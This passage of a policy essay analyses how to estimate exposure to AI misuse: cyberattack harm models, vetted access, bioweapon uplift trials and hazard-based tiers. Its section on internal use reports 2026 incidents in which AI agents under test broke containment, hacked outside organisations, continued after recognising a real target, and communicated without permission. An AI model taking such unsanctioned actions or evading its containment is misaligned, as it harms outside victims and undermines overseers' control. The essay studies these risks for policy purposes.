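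Multiplying 1.2 million people by the remaining 9% gives 108,000 people a week who receive a bad answer, but this isn't a reliable estimate. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary ones should be lower. But someone in a long conversation receives many answers, and one bad one may be enough to do harm. The estimate also lacks a dose-response step, because nobody knows how much a bad answer raises the chance of a suicide attempt.

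Rare conversations are also hard to count. If the software that looks for them wrongly flagged 1 ordinary user in 1,000, it would add about 800,000 people to the weekly total.

Anthropic has published similar studies of Claude. In June 2025 it reported that 2.9% of conversations were about emotional support, personal advice or companionship. A January 2026 study looked at 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. The researchers could not follow the users to find out whether their beliefs had changed.

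Anthropic's rate is per conversation and OpenAI's is per user per week, so the two are not directly comparable. If the problem were spread evenly, someone who had ten conversations a week would have about a 1 in 130 chance of encountering it each week. In practice, it is probably concentrated among fewer people, who encounter it repeatedly.

For slower harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, researchers have tried to relate the amount of use to the effect. In a four-week trial with 981 people, published in March 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and the type of conversation, and let people choose how long to spend on it, so lonely people may have used it more.

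### When someone uses the model to harm others

Developers' records are much less useful for measuring misuse. Criminals disguise their requests or spread them over several accounts, and developers have no record of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

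Victims may never have used the model. If a pensioner loses her savings to a phishing email that a criminal wrote with AI, her exposure depends on the criminal's access to the model and her own exposure to the criminal. The developer has most control over the criminal's access, because it decides who can use the model and on what terms. Email filters and banks' fraud checks can limit the pensioner's exposure to the criminal.

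#### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues combine both links in a calculation of the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they use the formula

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They divide cybercrime into ten types, carried out by five tiers of attacker. The most common type is phishing for passwords. They assume that without AI there would be 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% would succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the added attempts would succeed. The extra harm would be 16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year.

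For ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, the estimate assumes that AI adds 5,000 attempts to the existing 50,000. At a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, the added attempts would cost $12 billion a year. The ten types together would cost $67.9 billion a year if the model is available through a public API, an interface that lets anyone's software send it requests.

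To adjust for other ways of releasing the model, Anterola and colleagues use an exposure scalar. This is the AI-enabled harm expected under one release condition divided by the harm expected with public API access, so the scalar for a public API is 1. They break it down as

s = A × C × T × D + L

- A is access, or how easily the attackers can get to the model.
- C is the share of the model's dangerous capability that remains after safeguards.
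- T is throughput, which usage limits can reduce.
- D is the chance that monitoring fails to detect the attackers.
- L is leakage, for example through a stolen copy of the model.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of low-skilled criminals get past an identity check, the safeguards leave 80% of the model's capability, usage limits halve what each criminal can do, and monitoring misses a quarter of them. Without leakage, the scalar is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.001, a thousandth of the public exposure. Several imperfect measures can therefore combine to reduce exposure greatly. But leakage is added to the product, so if a stolen copy restored 1% of the public exposure, the scalar would rise to 0.011, and improving the other measures could not bring it below 0.01.

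The results for a model like Mythos Preview are:

| Release condition | Exposure scalar | AI-enabled harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Close to 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Open weights score higher than a public API because people can copy the model, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The figure for internal use covers only misuse by people, such as dishonest staff or thieves, so it excludes harm that an AI agent causes during the developer's own tests.

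#### The sum for vetted access

The scalar for vetted access varies by tier, because an identity check that stops a teenager may not stop a foreign intelligence service that has set up a front company. Multiplying each tier's harm under public access by its scalar gives the total for vetted access:

| Attackers | Harm with public API ($ million) | Scalar | Harm with vetted access ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
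| Tier 1: low-skilled, high-volume criminals | 26,400 | 0.001 | 26 |
| Tier 2: email fraudsters and small ransomware crews | 23,250 | 0.005 | 116 |
| Tier 3: gangs that break into large companies | 18,000 | 0.009 | 162 |
| Tier 4: groups with rare exploits or supply-chain access | 238 | 0.045 | 11 |
| Tier 5: state-level attackers | 10 | 0.090 | 1 |
| Total | 67,897 | | 316 |

Tier 3 attackers account for about a quarter of the harm with a public API but about half with vetted access, because vetting removes a larger share of the unskilled criminals than of Tier 3 attackers.

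Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the amount of property damage in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. To stay below that amount, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what a public API allows. They calculate that vetted access reduces it to about 0.5%.

### Can these figures support a decision?

The calculation shows the assumptions behind a release decision, but most of its inputs are guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe the scalars as their own priors, with no source, and say that developers should treat the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check. The conclusion about vetted access could easily change. If checks and monitoring left tier 3 gangs with 5% of their public exposure instead of 0.9%, the total would pass $1 billion.

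The sum also includes only the extra attacks that AI causes. Criminals who already send phishing emails could use the same model, but the calculation keeps their success rate at 10%. If it also rose to 12%, the additional harm from phishing would be $35.2 billion a year instead of $19.2 billion. The same change for every attack type in the three lower tiers would raise the public API total to about $164 billion and the vetted access total to about $0.8 billion. All these totals rise in proportion to the assumed current cost of cybercrime. That cost could be twice as high, which would put vetted access over the threshold.

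Anterola and colleagues also assume that AI does nothing for defenders, which makes their estimate too high, because a model that finds security flaws can help people fix them. They expect AI defences to be most mature in the two lowest tiers, which account for about 73% of the public API total. If defenders prevented half of the harm in those tiers, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if they prevented all of it, to $18.25 billion.

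#### An annual total and a single disaster

The $1 billion figure in California's law applies to a single incident, whereas the calculation adds up a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as a reference for scale. Still, their inputs can give a rough estimate for a single incident.

In these figures, only two types of attack cost more than $1 billion on average: disrupting critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and compromising systems on a national scale ($10 billion). With a public API, AI adds 1.2 infrastructure attempts a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and 0.24 national-scale attempts, each with a 0.1% chance. The yearly chance of an extra billion-dollar incident is therefore about 0.26%, or 1 in 380. With vetted access, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,200.

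But assessing the risk of a disaster requires the spread of possible damage as well as the average, because the average doesn't show how likely the rare, far more costly attacks are. The calculation also implies about one extra supply-chain attack every three years, in which criminals reach many victims through a supplier they all use, at an average cost of $500 million. If 1 in 10 of these cost more than $1 billion, the yearly chance of such an incident with a public API would be nearly 4%, about 14 times higher.

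*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. Two such worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused enormous damage in 2017. The report assesses attackers' capability separately from their willingness to attack, then estimates the damage. It considers what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the "elite exploits" that such worms need. Separating capability from willingness is useful because safeguards such as model refusals can keep someone from building a worm, while fear of prison can deter someone who is able to build one from releasing it.

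#### A line that every model crosses

The 60% success rate for tier 3 comes from a later evaluation on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, in which Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 in the earlier one. If that rate were zero, the total for a public API would still be $49.9 billion. A $1 billion limit would therefore not separate a model that can break into a company from one that can't.

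The $49.9 billion isn't an estimate for a weak model, because the calculation keeps the lower tiers' figures at the level of Mythos Preview. But $1 billion is only 0.2% of the $500 billion that the calculation assumes cybercrime already costs each year. A translation app that helped fraudsters write convincing emails in more languages might also reach $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues' strongest claim is that the public API exceeds $1 billion under every baseline they tried. This is probably right given their assumptions, but it does little to identify which models need special treatment.

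Their proposed minimum threshold is based on the model's success rate rather than the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing the simulated attack, with a fixed amount of computing per attempt, was distinguishable from zero. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for that rate to be above zero. With the interval they chose, however, a single success always meets this condition. A model with a true success rate of 5% would trigger the threshold in about 40% of ten-attempt tests. The threshold is a hazard-based tier because it doesn't depend on who can use the model.

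### How to get better inputs

#### What cybercrime costs today

*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) is the source of the $500 billion baseline. It reviewed 27 estimates, ranging from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Many came from security companies, which have a commercial reason to publish alarming figures. Police reports understate losses because many victims never file one. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, about 3% of the global baseline.

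Lukosiute and colleagues instead scaled up a UK government survey of businesses and an academic survey of individuals in the US, and added worldwide spending on security. They estimated about $200 billion a year in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses and response costs for businesses, and $100 billion in defence spending. Their 90% confidence interval for the total runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total excludes stolen intellectual property, lost business and damage to reputations.

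This baseline doesn't fit perfectly into a formula that multiplies attempts by success rate and harm. A company pays for antivirus software whether or not anyone attacks it, so the $100 billion in defence spending isn't harm per successful attack. The $500 billion total has some evidence behind it, but Anterola and colleagues chose how to divide it among their ten attack types.

A baseline lets assessors convert a damage limit into a percentage increase in cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that AI would have to increase cybercrime by about 20% to add $100 billion in damage a year, 2% to add $10 billion and 0.2% to add $1 billion. They also warn that the data are too incomplete to reveal such increases directly, even after they happen. A developer could therefore far exceed the $1 billion limit for years without anyone being able to tell from crime statistics.

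One proposal is to watch for specific signs, such as AI-written code in malware, criminals' discussions of AI tools in online forums, and changes in the number of people that fraud operations hire. These signs can show that criminals are using AI, but a dollar estimate would still require a model of how much AI helps them.

#### How much AI helps attackers

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, identifies only a handful of publications as the foundation for such models. One of them is by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, who set out a method with six steps:

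1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the wider danger, each with an attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these four factors for a world without useful AI.
4. Choose test results that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model achieved those results.
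6. Combine the answers in a simulation that carries their uncertainty through to the final estimate.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. They split each attack into stages and multiplied the chances of success at each stage, assuming the earlier stages had succeeded. Anterola and colleagues took these stage figures from the scenario of ransomware against small companies: 60% for getting in, 50% for running the attackers' code, 70% for gaining more control, 65% for moving through the network, 90% for collecting data, 85% for extracting it and 80% for causing the final damage. Multiplied together, these give an 8.4% chance that an attack succeeds at every stage.

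Small improvements compound in such a chain. If AI made each of the seven stages a tenth more likely to succeed, the whole attack would be almost twice as likely to succeed. The choice of evidence can also change the result considerably. Anterola and colleagues used the 60% from the simulated network instead of the 8.4%, and say they can't explain the sevenfold gap. With the lower figure, tier 3 would add about $2.5 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

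Murray and colleagues asked 43 cybersecurity experts to make estimates for a scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies, and nine agreed. For each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, every expert gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. After discussing their reasons in an online workshop, they estimated everything again. The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower.

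Because this takes weeks or months, the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts and produce estimates for all nine scenarios. On the one scenario that human experts had also assessed, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times its own. There are no human estimates of uplift for the other eight scenarios, although one expert checked the AI's figures for implausible values.

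The researchers turn each set of estimates for a quantity into a probability distribution with the mean

μ = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where a is the lowest value, m the best guess and b the highest. This can produce odd results if an estimator is overconfident. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers make between 2 and 108 attempts a year without AI, with a best guess of 10. The mean is 25. If the estimator then says that AI raises the best guess to 12 but gives a range of only 8 to 20, the mean falls to 12.7. AI appears to halve the number of attacks, although the best guess went up.

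In the study by Murray and colleagues, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios but appeared to reduce it for government espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to Claude's narrow ranges and partly to its assessment that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They call all their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Publishing numbers is still useful because a critic can point to the particular estimate that seems wrong, which is hard to do with a word such as "significant".

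*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that a risk estimate doesn't have to be a single value, and that developers have no specific guidance on how to present their estimates. A range for each scenario would be harder to mistake for a precise forecast than a total such as $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues did not carry uncertainty through their calculation, so the only range around their total comes from varying the baseline and a few other inputs.

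#### Who can get access

The cyber study assumes that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed its safeguards or because they have modified an open-weight model. It therefore estimates only the second link, from attacker to victim, and not the first, from model to attacker. A developer deciding between a public API and vetted access most needs an estimate of the first link, which Anterola and colleagues had to guess.

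Auditors could measure much of the exposure to a model. They could apply for vetted access with false identities and count how many applications succeed, try to trick the model into answering forbidden requests, and check how often monitoring catches a simulated attack. They could also test how well the company protects customers' accounts and its own copy of the model. Anterola and colleagues list most of these measurements but say some may not be publicly available.

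Confirming a low success rate takes many tests. If none of 300 false applications succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 applications without a success. Auditors would also need testers with the skills of each tier, since a check that stops amateurs may not stop a professional with a stolen passport.

Even an accurate measure of exposure to a model doesn't show how much harm restricting it would prevent, because attackers who can't get that model may use another developer's. An estimate of the benefit has to subtract the harm they could still do with the next best tool.

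### Biological weapons

Exposure is even harder to estimate for biological weapons because there have been so few attacks to learn from. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage, as they do for cyberattacks. If an attacker could complete a stage in several ways, they calculate the chance that at least one works. For three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so counting only one route would understate the risk.

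They suggest that AI's help with planning may not raise the overall risk much while the practical stages remain difficult. The absolute risk does stay low as long as any stage is very unlikely to succeed, but doubling the chance of success at any one stage still doubles the overall chance. Help with planning matters less mainly if attackers were already likely to succeed at it, since raising an 80% chance to 100% increases the overall chance by only a quarter. They also warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools are making the practical stages easier.

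Developers' tests mostly cover knowledge and written plans. According to Anterola and colleagues, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on laboratory protocols as people without it, and the figure for Opus 4.5 was 1.97. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. These trials were small, and Anthropic reported the results without confidence intervals, so the differences between models could be due to chance.

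#### What a laboratory trial can add

The laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gives better evidence because its 153 novices had to do the work themselves. Hong and colleagues, who published the trial in February 2026, randomly chose which novices could use mid-2025 AI models. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core steps.

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would nearly double the novices' success rate. The AI group did better on some tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

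Luca Righetti, one of the researchers behind the cybercrime baseline, has worked on turning such results into estimates of risk. According to Murray and colleagues, his 2025 work starts from a hypothetical finding, for example that AI increases by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. It then estimates how much this would raise the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic.

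A calculation of this kind could use the upper end of the trial's rough interval, a 6-point improvement, and assume that one novice a year has the motive, money and equipment to try. If someone who completes the laboratory steps has a 1% chance of completing everything else, AI adds a 0.06% chance of an attack each year, or about 1 in 1,700. If the chance of completing everything else is 10%, the added risk is about 1 in 170. Ten would-be attackers a year would raise either figure roughly tenfold. A larger trial could give a more precise estimate of the improvement, but it wouldn't show how many people want to try or how they would fare outside the laboratory.

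Anterola and colleagues would therefore ask panels of experts, including specialists in biological weapons and in defence against them, about each stage. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on this in connection with the EU's AI Act. The panels will have to rely heavily on judgements about attacks that have never happened, so nobody can check their estimates against recorded incidents, as cybersecurity experts sometimes can.

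## When is a tier based on hazard alone justified?

Estimates of exposure to AI models depend so heavily on guesses that a regulator might prefer to set tiers without them. Under EU chemicals law, officials can list a substance as one of "very high concern" without estimating how much of it reaches anybody, if it barely breaks down and builds up in living things. The reasons for not requiring an estimate apply much better to some AI releases than to others.

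### The persistence rule for chemicals

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, treats a substance as very persistent if its half-life is more than 60 days in water or more than 180 days in soil. It treats a substance as very bioaccumulative if the concentration in fish or other aquatic species is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. A substance that meets both criteria qualifies for REACH's list of substances of very high concern, even if nobody has shown that it is toxic. A toxic substance qualifies at lower levels of persistence and bioaccumulation.

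ECHA's *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2017 draft for public comment) gives reasons for assessing some substances on hazard alone. The amount already in the environment may not fall when companies stop releasing the substance. Scientists may not notice its effects early, because they may appear only after many years and over a wide area. Scientists also can't reliably set a safe concentration. Exposure still matters, but nobody can estimate it far enough ahead, and by the time anyone can measure it, it may be too late to reduce it.

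The evidence for persistence can therefore come entirely from chemistry. For a fluorinated substance that the EU listed in 2023, ECHA's *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* cites the stability of the carbon-fluorine bond, a 28-day test in which none of the substance biodegraded, and similar substances with half-lives over 1,000 years in air.

Only the listing of a substance can be done without assessing exposure. *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2011), the legal text of REACH, requires a company to begin its safety assessment with the substance's hazards, including its persistence. If the substance meets the hazard criteria, the company must also assess exposure and describe the risk. For a persistent substance, this includes estimating how much escapes into the environment from each use. A company that doesn't want to do more tests can treat its substance as if it met the criteria, much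 as OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology without definitive evidence.

The finding restricts companies more if the EU later requires authorisation for the substance. To keep using it, a company then has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks and that no suitable alternative exists. Showing that it controls exposure well is not enough. Under REACH, the same hazard finding therefore first triggers an assessment and later nearly decides whether a company can keep using the substance.

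### Which AI releases can't be undone?

Publishing a model's weights is the closest AI equivalent to releasing a persistent chemical. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model, because people can keep their copies and pass them on. If the model has dangerous capabilities, AISI considers the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Theft of the weights has much the same effect, though a thief who wants an advantage over others may keep the copy secret.

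If people can reach a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can add filters, close accounts or switch the model off. Future exposure is still hard to predict, but the developer can respond to what it sees. The harm may still be permanent, because switching off a model doesn't recall a pathogen that someone has already made with its help. Hosting therefore solves only part of the problem for a model with strong biological capabilities.

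The comparison with chemicals is weakened by the fact that a published model can become less dangerous with time. The fluorinated substance will be the same in a century, but companies can fix the software flaws a model can find, though they may not do so quickly enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. The persistence argument is still stronger for biological capabilities than for cybersecurity, because most software is eventually fixed, while nobody can make the human body resistant to every pathogen.

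### Does internal use mean almost no exposure?

Anterola and colleagues' exposure scalar for internal use is close to zero, but it covers only misuse by people. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents harmed or tried to harm outsiders during tests run by the agents' own developers or evaluators.

OpenAI had never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI was testing the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do.

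Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model's malicious code ran on 15 real systems.

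AISI had a similar experience in late July. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It found no resulting harm, partly because a volunteer on a software project noticed and rejected malicious code.

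Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. If so, internal testing can expose outsiders to this kind of harm more than public release does, even though public release is usually the greater source of exposure.

The incidents are weaker evidence for ranking models by capability alone. At Anthropic and AISI, the agents could reach outsiders because of how people had set up the tests, and the same agents might have reached nobody on a properly sealed network. Anthropic's most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of its three models, which continued after recognising that its target was real, while the newest model stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three incidents, but capability tiers would probably have placed Opus 4.7 below Mythos 5, which caused a less serious breach.

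OpenAI's case supports hazard-based rules better, because the agents got past the controls through their own skill. When a model's ability determines whether its containment holds, a developer can't estimate exposure without first knowing the hazard.

### Why exposure estimates may stay poor

#### No base rate

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. At AISI, about 1 run in 12 included an unsanctioned action. The rates aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted successful breaches across many tests, while AISI also counted failed attempts and looked at one evaluation with open internet access. AISI's runs also weren't all independent, since later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, and an assessor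 who needed a probability for ordinary use could defend almost any figure between them, and some outside them.

#### Attackers who adapt

A measurement of how many criminals get around a model's safeguards can go out of date as soon as one of them shares a method. Estimates of hazard also go out of date, because people find better ways of using a model after its release. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do. But a developer can test a hosted model directly for a newly discovered ability, whereas it can't observe criminals who have moved to another service.

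#### Data that the developer holds

Anthropic found its breaches by reading its own transcripts. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed them. Hugging Face detected an intrusion by OpenAI's agents and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

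Outside investigators depend on what the developer agrees to show them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. But according to OpenAI, the agents had been communicating without permission since May.

A regulator therefore has good reason to distrust a developer's claim that exposure is low. It could respond by acting on hazard alone or by demanding the logs, but complete logs don't exist for open-weight models.

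### How long does a limit on access protect anyone?

Keeping a model's weights private prevents less harm once someone else publishes an equally capable model. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

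AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier in cybersecurity, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. On tests of individual skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, reached the same conclusion.

The gap between open-weight and closed models varies. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, performed significantly below the newest closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would raise Epoch AI's four-month estimate to nearly eight months.

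A few months can still be valuable. AISI calls them preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers have models as good. But a developer that withholds its weights should count only the harm it prevents during those months. If it treats the protection as permanent, it will overestimate the benefit many times over.

### What hazard-only tiers cost

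A rule that ignores exposure also delays a model's potential benefits. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since a well-staffed technology company can make use of a new model much faster than a hospital.

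AISI lists other benefits of open weights. Organisations can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. An outright ban on publishing a class of models would remove these benefits, including for users who pose no danger.

A fixed hazard threshold also covers more models every year. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less. If current trends continue, a tier that begins at today's frontier will include open-weight models within months and models on home computers in about a year. A tier that covers nearly every model no longer helps anyone choose among them, just as California's cancer warnings don't help shoppers choose because they appear on so many products.

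Regulators could keep raising the threshold, but that would not make the older models any less capable. The better reason to remove a model from the tier is that restricting it no longer prevents much harm, because everyone can get an equally capable one. To judge that, regulators have to know who already has access to which models, so a tier that began with hazard alone eventually needs some information about exposure.

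### An illustrative decision

A simple calculation can show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. Suppose that it costs C and would avert a loss of L, and that the probability of the harm without it is p. On average it saves p × L, so it is worth applying when

p > C ÷ L

With invented figures, suppose that a safeguard costs $10 million and that misuse of the model, if it happened, would cause $1 billion of damage a year. The loss that the safeguard averts depends on how long the misuse would otherwise last:

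| Situation | Damage averted | Probability above which the safeguard is worth applying |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model that the developer would withdraw after a month of misuse | $83 million (1 month) | 12% |
| Open weights, with an equally capable open model due in four months | $333 million (4 months) | 3% |
| Open weights, with no equally capable open model for five years | $5 billion (5 years) | 0.2% |

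Suppose experts estimate exposure and conclude that the probability of harm is between 0.5% and 10%. The top of this range is 20 times the bottom, but the estimate is precise enough for two of the decisions. The safeguard is worth applying even at 0.5% if no rival is due for five years, and it isn't worth applying to the hosted model even at 10%. If a rival is due in four months, the decision depends on whether the probability is above 3%, so a better exposure estimate would be useful only in that case.

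The calculation also shows why irreversibility can justify acting on hazard alone. Irreversibility makes L larger, which lowers the probability needed to justify acting. If L is large enough, even the most optimistic exposure estimate is above that threshold, and a regulator can stop estimating exposure for each model without making worse decisions.

Most of these safeguards will prove unnecessary. If the probability of harm is just above 3%, about 97 of every 100 models that receive the safeguard would have done no damage without it. Applying it is still the right decision on average, but companies will be able to cite many harmless models that a regulator held back.

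The result also depends on whether the cost grows over time. If the safeguard costs $2.5 million a month, mostly in lost benefits, the required probability is 3% in all three cases, because the cost grows as fast as the damage averted. Irreversibility then matters instead because a developer can't take back published weights, whereas it can publish withheld weights when the evidence becomes reassuring and so avoid most of the remaining cost.

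The answer also depends on who weighs the cost of a safeguard against the expected damage. The developer pays for the safeguard, but most of the damage falls on other people. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, it will require a probability ten times as high before it acts. A regulator can make the opposite mistake, requiring safeguards too readily because it imagines ever larger disasters. A $10 million safeguard is worth applying against a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion loss, and it is easy to imagine a disaster that large for almost any capable model.

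### Hazard as a trigger and hazard as a verdict

Using hazard to decide which models need a closer look is much easier to justify than using it to decide what happens to them. If the hazard test wrongly flags a model, the result is an unnecessary assessment and some delay. The test should take much less work than the full assessment and should miss few dangerous models. The full assessment has to finish before the developer does anything it can't undo, and refusal must be a possible outcome.

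Z.ai came close to this in August 2026. It said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). A researcher quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after evaluating the model with vetted security partners.

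Z.ai delayed at the right time, before the irreversible step of publishing the weights. But it had announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests that it expected to publish them regardless of the test results. AISI also warns that people with the weights can often easily reverse safety training, so safeguards that Z.ai trained into the model during those two weeks may not last.

A trigger for internal safeguards has to come even earlier. The 2026 incidents happened during the tests that developers and AISI use to measure hazard, so a test's security can't depend on its result. Before testing a new model, a developer has to assume what it might be able to do, based on the previous model's results or on the new model's training compute.

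Using hazard as the final verdict, with no assessment of the individual case, requires much more. It is justified if all of the following are true:

- Nobody could undo the release, or nobody could undo the harm.
- Tests have demonstrated the dangerous ability, so the large loss in the calculation isn't just imagined.
- For nearly every model in the tier, the lowest defensible probability of harm is still above C ÷ L.
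- The restriction still prevents harm, because no equally capable model is freely available.
- The regulator has to review the tier by a fixed date.

Someone still has to estimate exposure to check the third condition, but only once for the whole class, much as EU officials presume exposure under the generic risk approach. If experts can't agree on even a minimum probability, the calculation can't justify the rule. Legislators may still adopt the rule out of caution, but they should then defend it as a choice about how much uncertainty to accept.

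The best candidate for a rule based on hazard alone is a ban on publishing the weights of a model that substantially helps novices make a dangerous pathogen, because the harm would be irreversible and the potential loss enormous. But tests would have to show that the model provides this help, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no overall benefit for novices. The evidence on those models supports further assessment, but not yet an automatic ban.

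A tier based on hazard alone is harder to justify for open-weight models with strong cybersecurity skills, because defenders benefit from them too and an equally capable open model may be only months away. For these models, hazard should trigger an assessment, and the decision should depend on its findings. The same applies to most hosted models, since their developers can withdraw them.

If irreversibility is the main reason to act on hazard alone, open-weight models should be the first that governments review for cybersecurity risk. But according to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for this risk and so far doesn't cover open-weight models.

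## How should a tier be labelled when harm has not been shown?

Most people who hear about a model's tier hear only its name. If the name is "high risk", they will reasonably assume that someone has estimated the probability of harm, even when the developer has only tested what the model can do. OpenAI replaced names of this kind in 2025.

### From "risk" to "capability"

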